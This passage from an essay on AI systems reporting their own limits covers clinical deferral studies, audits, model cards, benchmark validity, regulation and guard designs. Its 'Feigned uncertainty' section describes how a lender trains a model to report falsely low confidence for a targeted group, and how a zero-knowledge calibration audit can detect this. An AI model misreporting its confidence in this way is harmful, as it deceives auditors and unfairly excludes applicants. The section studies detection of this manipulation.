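A system can also hide a doubtful prediction and leave the case to a clinician. Google DeepMind (2023) announced CoDoC, a program that learns when to use an AI model's diagnosis and when to defer to clinicians. CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than a UK breast cancer screening programme in which two specialists read each X-ray, with a further opinion if they disagree, and it did not miss more cancers.

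The announcement describes the medical setting as hypothetical, so the result probably comes from combining the AI's outputs with decisions clinicians had already made. A similar German study did use existing records. AuntMinnieEurope's *Why radiologists and AI must work together on breast cancer screening* reports that the study covered nearly 1.2 million mammograms and found that sharing the work between software and radiologists could improve accuracy and reduce workload. The software's developer took part in the study.

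Calculations from past records assume that clinicians who learn that the AI has declined a case will decide as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. Each clinician assessed nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was contributing to it. They saw no AI predictions for the first three patients. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw every prediction, while 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the least accurate ones.

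Jabbour and colleagues selected those predictions by hand. The model was right about only 10% of them on average, so the test concerned how people react to good abstentions, not how well a model can choose them. For these conditions, the results were as follows:

| What clinicians saw | Correct diagnoses | False alarms, as a share of absent conditions | Missed diagnoses, as a share of present conditions |
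|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 27% | 39% |
| The inaccurate prediction | 56% | 43% | 44% |
| A message that the model defers | 64% | 21% | 46% |

Withholding bad predictions removed most of the harm to accuracy. Explanations helped less in an earlier study by Jabbour's team. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, systematically biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by over 11 points without an explanation and by about 9 points with one.

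But clinicians who saw the deferral message raised fewer false alarms and missed more diagnoses than they did without AI. The rise in missed diagnoses could be due to chance, but they also missed 35% more treatments, a statistically significant increase. Some may have taken the message to mean that the condition was absent, although all of them had passed a check that they understood it. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the conditions with visible predictions came to mind more easily, or that the message made cases seem harder and led clinicians to overthink them.

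Abstention may not have caused all of the increase. Every clinician saw the patients without AI first, so tiredness could have affected the later cases. Clinicians who saw the inaccurate predictions also missed more diagnoses than they did without AI, and their miss rate of 44% was close to the other group's 46%.

CoDoC and Jabbour's experiment support different conclusions mainly because their results cover different cases. CoDoC's result covers all the patients, including those for whom the AI's diagnosis is better than a clinician's. Jabbour and colleagues' main results cover only the conditions for which the AI was wrong or gave no diagnosis. A hospital could therefore benefit from deferral overall, but less than a calculation from past records predicts.

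Suppose that 1,000 patients have a disease and that doctors without AI would miss 390 of them, or 39%. An AI system handles 600 of these patients and misses 150, then passes the other 400 to doctors. If the doctors still miss 39%, they miss 156, for a total of 306. If being told that the system deferred raises their miss rate to 46%, they miss 184, for a total of 334. The system then reduces the number of missed patients by 56 instead of the predicted 84, a third less. A hospital could avoid this by having doctors record their own diagnosis before they learn whether the system deferred, though this would take up some of the time that deferral saves.

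### Feigned uncertainty

All of this assumes that no one has falsified the system's reports. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender who wants to avoid lending to a certain group. Refusing the applicants outright might attract a regulator's attention, so the lender makes its model report artificially low confidence about them. The system then refers them to a slow and demanding review, and many give up. Abstention can harm some groups unintentionally, but this lender uses it to exclude one deliberately.

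To show that this is possible, Rabanser and colleagues trained a model on loan records to predict repayment. They targeted applicants under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements. For everyone else, they trained the model in the usual way. For the targeted applicants, they trained it towards a probability of

ε + (1 − ε)/C for the correct answer and (1 − ε)/C for each other answer,

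where C is the number of possible answers and ε sets how much confidence remains. With two answers and ε at 0.2, the model learns to give the correct answer 60%. If the lender refers every case below 80% to review, nearly all of these applicants end up there.

An audit of the model's accuracy would find nothing wrong. The model was right about 93.6% of the targeted applicants before this training and 93.7% afterwards, and its overall accuracy barely changed. But a model that is right 94% of the time and reports 60% confidence is badly calibrated, and this is what Confidential Guardian looks for:

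1. The lender commits to one model, using a cryptographic method that prevents it from substituting another later.
2. An auditor supplies a reference dataset of cases with known outcomes.
3. The lender runs the model on these cases and proves that the results came from the committed model.
4. The procedure groups the cases into bands by confidence and compares each band's average confidence with its accuracy.
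5. The auditor learns only whether the gap in every band is below an agreed limit.

Steps 3 to 5 use a zero-knowledge proof, which can show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. The lender can therefore keep its model confidential but can't falsify the result. On the loan data, the manipulation left a gap of 11 points in the band that contained the targeted applicants. This was smaller than 34 points, probably because the band also contained applicants about whom the model was rightly unsure.

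The method has several weaknesses. The reference dataset must include enough of the targeted group, which made up only 2% of the loan data, and detection became less reliable as Rabanser and colleagues removed such cases. A model can also be badly calibrated by accident, so they treat a failed audit as a reason to investigate, not as proof of discrimination. The proof can be slow. It took 0.42 seconds per case for the loan model, but 333 seconds for a network that estimates age from photographs. For 1,000 reference cases, that is 7 minutes compared with almost four days, and large language models are far bigger than the age network.

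Errors within a band can also cancel, as they did for the hospital's patients with a 10% estimate. Suppose the 60% band contains 100 targeted applicants and 425 others, and the model is right for 94% of the targeted applicants and 52% of the others. The band's overall accuracy is then exactly 60%, so the lender passes the check. To protect a particular group, an auditor has to check that group separately.

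An institution may profit when its model misreports uncertainty. The lender gains when its model reports too little confidence, while a company that sells diagnostic software may gain when its model reports too much. The strong form of the legitimacy thesis is therefore incomplete if it requires only that a model report its limits, because someone outside the institution must also be able to test those reports. Testing an abstention requires knowing what the model would have answered. The hospital's software could store each estimate it withholds, so that an auditor can later compare it with the patient's outcome.

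### Warning fatigue

People may start to ignore even well-meant warnings if they see too many of them. Hospitals have long had this problem with software that warns doctors about drug interactions and allergies. A 2006 review of studies by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. Many of the overrides were probably reasonable, but a doctor who dismisses nine alerts in ten may dismiss an important one out of habit.

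How often a warning is justified depends heavily on its false alarms. Suppose the hospital's model produces 1,000 estimates a month and 50 of them are seriously wrong:

| Wrong estimates flagged | Right estimates flagged | Warnings a month | Share of warnings that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 420 | 10% |
| 80% | 10% | 135 | 30% |
| 60% | 2% | 49 | 61% |

A doctor who ignored every warning from the first check would be right nine times out of ten. Warnings from the last check are much more believable, but it misses 20 wrong estimates a month instead of 10. Warning fatigue is therefore a good objection to warning about everything unusual, as a test based on the convex hull may do. It is a weaker objection to warnings in general, because a hospital can measure how many are justified and adjust the check.

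Kim and colleagues' experiment lasted only about 20 minutes, so it can't show whether people stop noticing hedges over months. It does provide some evidence on a related worry, that people who see hedges on some answers will trust the others too much. The hedges didn't make people in either group worse at catching wrong answers that came without one. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, people in the first-person group were right 44% of the time. People in the impersonal group were right 33% of the time, the same as people who never saw hedges.

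### Disclaimers that shift responsibility

Some of Kim and colleagues' participants suspected that the system hedged for its own benefit. One thought it did so "to absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong". A software company could deliberately avoid responsibility by attaching a warning to every estimate and blaming the doctor for any mistake. If warnings cost the company nothing and protect it from blame, it has a reason to warn too often, which is a milder version of the lender's trick.

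The same kind of check can expose a false label by showing that the estimates the company called unreliable are as accurate as the rest.

By Calabresi's principle, a warning should shift responsibility to the doctor only if it makes the mistake easy for her to avoid. A note that the training data included nobody under 40 gives her a specific reason to order more tests. If she has time to order them but ignores the note, she bears some of the responsibility. A banner saying that AI can make mistakes doesn't help her avoid this one, so it shifts no responsibility to her. Even a specific warning shifts little responsibility to someone who has no other source to consult, like the readers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments.

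Specific warnings can also make a company more accountable. If its software flags the estimates for only some patients, the company implies that it found no problem with the others, and a patient harmed by an unflagged estimate can ask why the check missed it.

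## What a requirement would ask of research and deployment

A patient harmed by a model's estimate that came with no warning about its reliability will get a useful explanation only if someone had a duty to look for the fault. That duty can begin with the researchers who publish the model, long before a hospital buys it.

### Why researchers leave limitations out

For *REAL ML* (2022), Smith, Amershi and colleagues interviewed or surveyed 24 machine-learning researchers and six experts from neighbouring fields such as psychology. More than half of the 30 feared that admitting limitations would get a paper rejected. One participant said that reviewers could reject a paper for mentioning too few limitations or too many. Several had played down or omitted limitations because reviewers value results that apply widely. Junior researchers found limitations harder to recognise, partly because few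 published papers discuss them.

REAL ML itself is a set of exercises for researchers who are writing up a study:

1. Think about where limitations could have come from, such as a lack of time, a failed experiment or the choice of dataset.
2. List the study's limitations, with the source and type of each.
3. For each one, consider what the team could have done instead, and what reviewers, other researchers, practitioners and the people affected need to know.
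4. Draft a limitations section that gives priority to the most serious consequences.

The first two exercises take about 45 minutes and the others at least an hour. Smith and colleagues found it better to begin with sources, because people who saw a list of types too early tended to stick to its examples. For the hospital's model, one source would be the decision to train on patients aged 40 to 80 instead of adding younger patients' records from other hospitals. A doctor needs to know the age range, while a researcher who wants to reuse the model also needs to know that transfers to a hospice are counted as discharges.

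All four people who used a near-final version of the exercises on their own work felt better prepared to write about its limitations. But they came from the team's own institutions or worked closely with it, and nobody tested whether their readers understood the research better. The exercises also don't remove researchers' fear that reviewers will reject their papers. Participants suggested giving reviewers a version too, which seems sensible. Conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics have since required a limitations section, so an author there no longer stands out by including one.

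One participant objected that speculative warnings can do harm, citing advice to pregnant women that lasted for decades without evidence. A limitations section can reduce this risk by separating failures found in testing from conditions nobody has tested.

A model card does a similar job for a trained model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed these short documents in 2019 to record a model's intended uses, unsuitable uses, and test results for different groups of people. The hospital's card would have a row for each age group, and readers would easily notice an empty row for patients under 40. But developers often leave out the most useful parts. Weixin Liang and colleagues studied about 32,000 model cards on the website Hugging Face and found that developers filled in the training section most often and the limitations and evaluation sections much less.

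### What a test score supports

Even a complete card can mislead a reader who infers too much from its scores. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, validity belongs to the inference and not to the benchmark. If M is the measured score, A a set of further assumptions and I the conclusion, the inference is valid when

M ∧ A → I,

which means that the score and the assumptions together imply the conclusion. Researchers should therefore state the conclusion they want, list the conditions it needs, collect evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the conclusion to fit the evidence. For the hospital's model, some possible conclusions are:

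| Conclusion from a good test score | What must also be true |
|---|---|
| The model will do as well on new patients from the same population | The test patients are a large random sample and played no part in training |
| It will do as well at other hospitals | Its accuracy holds up on different patients and with other measures of error |
| It predicts the risk of dying | The recorded outcome really represents death, which hospice transfers may prevent |
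| Doctors should use it to allocate intensive-care beds | The rule for using it reflects the costs and benefits, treats groups fairly and has no harmful side effects |

A narrower conclusion can still be useful. Researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs, by following the original procedure. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed the same. The original scores are therefore decent evidence of which model is better, but not of how many photographs a model will get right elsewhere. Similarly, a hospital might use published scores to choose between two models, but not to promise patients a particular error rate.

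Claims about limits need the same care. In a 2017 competition, 160 teams tried to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out, including their school grades and whether their families would face hardship. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score for any outcome was 0.23. This result supports the claim that predictions from the data usually available will probably be poor, but not the broader claim that nobody can predict such outcomes. The data covered only 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables for each, and later interviews found influences that the survey had missed, such as one girl's strong network of friends and relatives.

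### When a test can't reveal the error

Nickel (2024) argues in *No free delivery service* that the usual test on held-out data can fail completely when developers collect data passively, taking whatever people happen to produce. For example, a film website has ratings only for the films its users chose to watch, often after the site recommended them, but its developers want to predict what every user would think of every film.

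A table of film ratings has a row for each user and a column for each film. Its rank, k, is roughly the number of separate factors behind the ratings. If k is 1, each rating is a number for the user multiplied by a number for the film. If one user rates two films 2 and 4, and another rates the first film 3, the second user's rating of the other film must be 6, because each user's second rating is twice the first. If k is 2, that rating could be anything. Setting aside some of the known ratings as a test wouldn't help, because none of them restricts the missing one.

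In general, every user and every film needs at least k ratings that connect it to others with at least k. Otherwise, infinitely many tables match the known ratings and disagree about the rest. On most websites a few users rate a great deal and most rate little, so the share of users who meet the condition falls quickly as k grows. With figures that Nickel chose to match a well-known set of book ratings, the share is at most

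(8/k)^2.38 for k of 8 or more,

or 59% when k is 10, 11% when it is 20 and 0.2% when it is 100.

Nickel then fitted 100 different tables of rank 50 to MovieLens, a standard set of film ratings. All matched the known ratings almost exactly, but the typical gap between two tables' values for a missing rating was 23% to 49% of the whole range, depending on the pair. The problem also affects some people more than others. At rank 60, the condition held for 67% of technicians and only 14% of homemakers.

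The theorem relies on strong assumptions. It treats all tables that match the data as equally likely, even those with absurd values, and weights every user-film pair equally. Developers with good reason to expect more regular tastes can predict more, but they can't confirm that reason with the same data. Nickel also accepts that a test remains valid for cases like those in the records.

The hospital can therefore still test its model on a random sample of patients who receive the usual care. The result matters if the hospital wants to know how very ill patients would do without intensive care. Doctors rarely withhold it from them, so the records contain few such cases, and ten more years of records would add few. Nickel recommends deliberately collecting the missing combinations of patient and treatment, but doing so here would often be unethical. The researchers can at least report how patients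 came to be in the test data and which combinations are rare.

### What current rules require

Four official texts show how much of this has become a duty for organisations: Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) and the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). None makes the strong form of the legitimacy thesis a general legal duty.

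| Text | Legal force | Kind of limit it mainly covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Binding, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Documented |
| NIST framework | Voluntary | Documented, with one item that implies a check in the running system |
| FDA guidance | Non-binding draft | Documented |
| Federal Reserve guidance | No enforceable standards | Documented, and communicated by staff |

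Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use that describe the system's purpose, its expected accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for particular groups of people. The final text doesn't include Cao and Yousefzadeh's proposal that models report extrapolation with every decision. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limitations and disregard its output. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, which probably include the hospital's model.

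Under NIST's earlier Knowledge Limits principle, the system declares its own limits. Item 2.2 of the "Map" function in NIST's framework shifts that duty to the organisation, which documents the limits and how people will use and oversee the output. However, under item 2.6 of the "Measure" function, a system should fail safely if it operates beyond its knowledge limits, which would be difficult without some check on each case.

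The FDA draft covers the documents that manufacturers submit to market a medical device that uses AI. It makes recommendations on labelling, the user interface and monitoring after release, and includes an example model card. It also encourages manufacturers to collect evidence on whether a device benefits patients of different ages, sexes, races and ethnicities similarly, which would expose the lack of young patients in the hospital's data. But the FDA still listed it as a draft in July 2026, and even a final version would only make recommendations. The agency has finalized a related document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), on changes that manufacturers plan in advance, which matter here because a new version of a model may have new limits.

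The US bank guidance is the most detailed about what people should do with a known limit. If a bank wants to use a model for a new purpose, it should consider analysing that use and its limitations. If it urgently needs a model that nobody has validated yet, it should explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and perhaps restrict its use. But the guidance is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to request information about these. The guidance also excludes software that only follows fixed rules, so it might not cover a bank's check on whether an applicant is inside a model's age range, although the model's safe use depends on that check.

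### Inside the model, beside it or on paper

Developers who go beyond documents have to decide whether the model should track its own limits or a separate program should. A model that estimates its own uncertainty can use everything it computes about a case. But the developers have to retest this estimate after each round of training, and one fault in the training can distort both the answer and its stated uncertainty. The hospital's model might return "4%, with a range of 3% to 5%" for the 23-year-old because the training data contained no young patients whose outcomes would have shown that such a range was too narrow.

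In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) develop the case for a separate guard. In the engineering tradition they describe, nobody can give strong assurance that a large neural network is safe, because people can't analyse how it works and tests cover only a small part of its possible inputs, so engineers should surround it with simpler systems that they can verify within a narrow domain. For example, automatic emergency braking uses a simple sensor and the physics of the vehicle, and engineers can verify it for a domain such as "forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph".

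The hospital could add a rule that withholds the estimate for anyone outside the ages of 40 to 80. The developers could test this rule on every whole-number age from 0 to 120 with 121 inputs, but they couldn't test the model on every possible record. Zhou and colleagues suggest a standard for liability that fits such easy checks. Under it, liability depends on whether any available and diligent method could have predicted the harm, not on whether the system or its designers did, so a company couldn't excuse itself by saying that its model gave no warning.

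A guard must be independent of what it guards. If a car's guard tests each planned manoeuvre against the car's own picture of the road, it will approve driving into an obstacle missing from that picture. For the same reason, an assessor that used only the mortality model's confidence would approve the estimate for the 23-year-old.

Simple guards also intervene unnecessarily. A car that brakes hard for a harmless object may get hit from behind. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest a middle layer. If the main system identifies an object as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, a second system with a different and perhaps simpler model might classify the object only as a possible hazard and have the car change lanes before the emergency brake reacts. In the hospital, an assessor could flag doubtful patients within the age range, leaving the fixed rule to handle everyone outside it.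 Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that it is hard to show how much the middle layer helps in any particular case.

An assessor's records of the model's past failures may not apply after an update. A document costs little, but it does nothing if the doctor doesn't read it. Applied to the hospital's model, the three options would probably work as follows:

| Problem | Document | Uncertainty from the model itself | Separate check |
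|---|---|---|---|
| A patient aged 23 | Works if the doctor remembers the age range | Unreliable | Works |
| An unusual combination of ordinary values | Fails | May work | Works if the check compares whole records |
| A group whose past estimates were too low | Works once someone finds the group and updates the document | Fails until the developers retrain the model | Works once enough outcomes are available |
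| A heart condition with no field in the record | General warning only | Fails | Fails |

The hospital should therefore rely mainly on a separate check and define in a document what the check must enforce. The model's own uncertainty can be an extra input to the check if tests on new patients show that it helps.

This is harder for a tool built on a general-purpose language model, because the company that trains the model can't foresee every use. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) noted in *Auditing large language models* that nobody had settled how to divide responsibility between that company and the developers who adapt its model. They proposed separate audits of the company, the model and each application. A reasonable division would have the company publish what it tested, and have the developers of the hospital's tool declare the domain and run the check, since they know what doctors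 will use the tool for.

### A requirement that someone could test

For the hospital's mortality model, a requirement might read as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

1. The developers declare that the model is for patients aged 40 to 80 at this hospital and helps doctors decide whom to watch closely. They claim that over a year, the death rate in each ten-year age group will be within three percentage points of the average estimate.
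2. Each month, the hospital adds up the estimates to get the expected number of deaths and compares it with the actual number. If the two differ by more than three standard deviations, the hospital stops showing estimates until someone has found the cause.
3. The software withholds the estimate if the patient is outside the age range, or if the record is further from the training data than those of 99% of similar patients. It tells the doctor why and stores the estimate.
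4. Once a year, an auditor whom the developers didn't choose repeats the tests on records the developers haven't seen. The auditor also compares the stored estimates with what happened to the patients.
5. The developers publish a dated list of what nobody has examined, such as the model's accuracy for patients with inherited heart conditions and its effect on doctors' decisions.

The developers can set the threshold in clause 3 by the conformal rule. They take 999 held-out patients, all within the age range, measure how far each patient's record is from the training data, and use the 990th smallest distance as the threshold. A new patient from the same population then has about a 1% chance of exceeding it. Among 500 such patients a month, the software would withhold about 5 estimates. If it withheld 25, the hospital would have evidence of a shift before it knew how many patients had died.

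The test in clause 2 is slower but measures accuracy directly. If each of the 500 patients has an estimated risk of 10%, the hospital expects 50 deaths, and three standard deviations is about 20 deaths. A calibrated model would set off a false alarm less than once in 30 years. If the true death rate rose to 15%, the test would detect the change in about 71% of months. The test is much weaker for small groups. Among 50 patients with the same estimate, a doubling of the death rate to 20% would trigger the alarm in only about 29% of months, so the hospital would need to combine several months of data. An alarm may also occur because doctors use the estimates well and fewer patients die than expected.

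The auditor in clause 4 needs the power to make changes. The Federal Reserve guidance uses the term "effective challenge" for criticism from people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get a model corrected. In the hospital, this could mean requiring the auditor's agreement before anyone switches the estimates back on after an alarm.

The hospital should also publish the share of its patients who receive an estimate, which would expose developers who declared a tiny domain to pass. For a model that recommends films, a declared domain and a short list of untested uses would be enough. The bank guidance similarly matches the amount of oversight to how much depends on a model.

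An auditor can test even the list in clause 5 by looking for something nobody has examined that the list omits. If the developers never tested the model on patients transferred from other hospitals and left that group off the list, they have broken the requirement, even if the model's estimates for those patients prove accurate.
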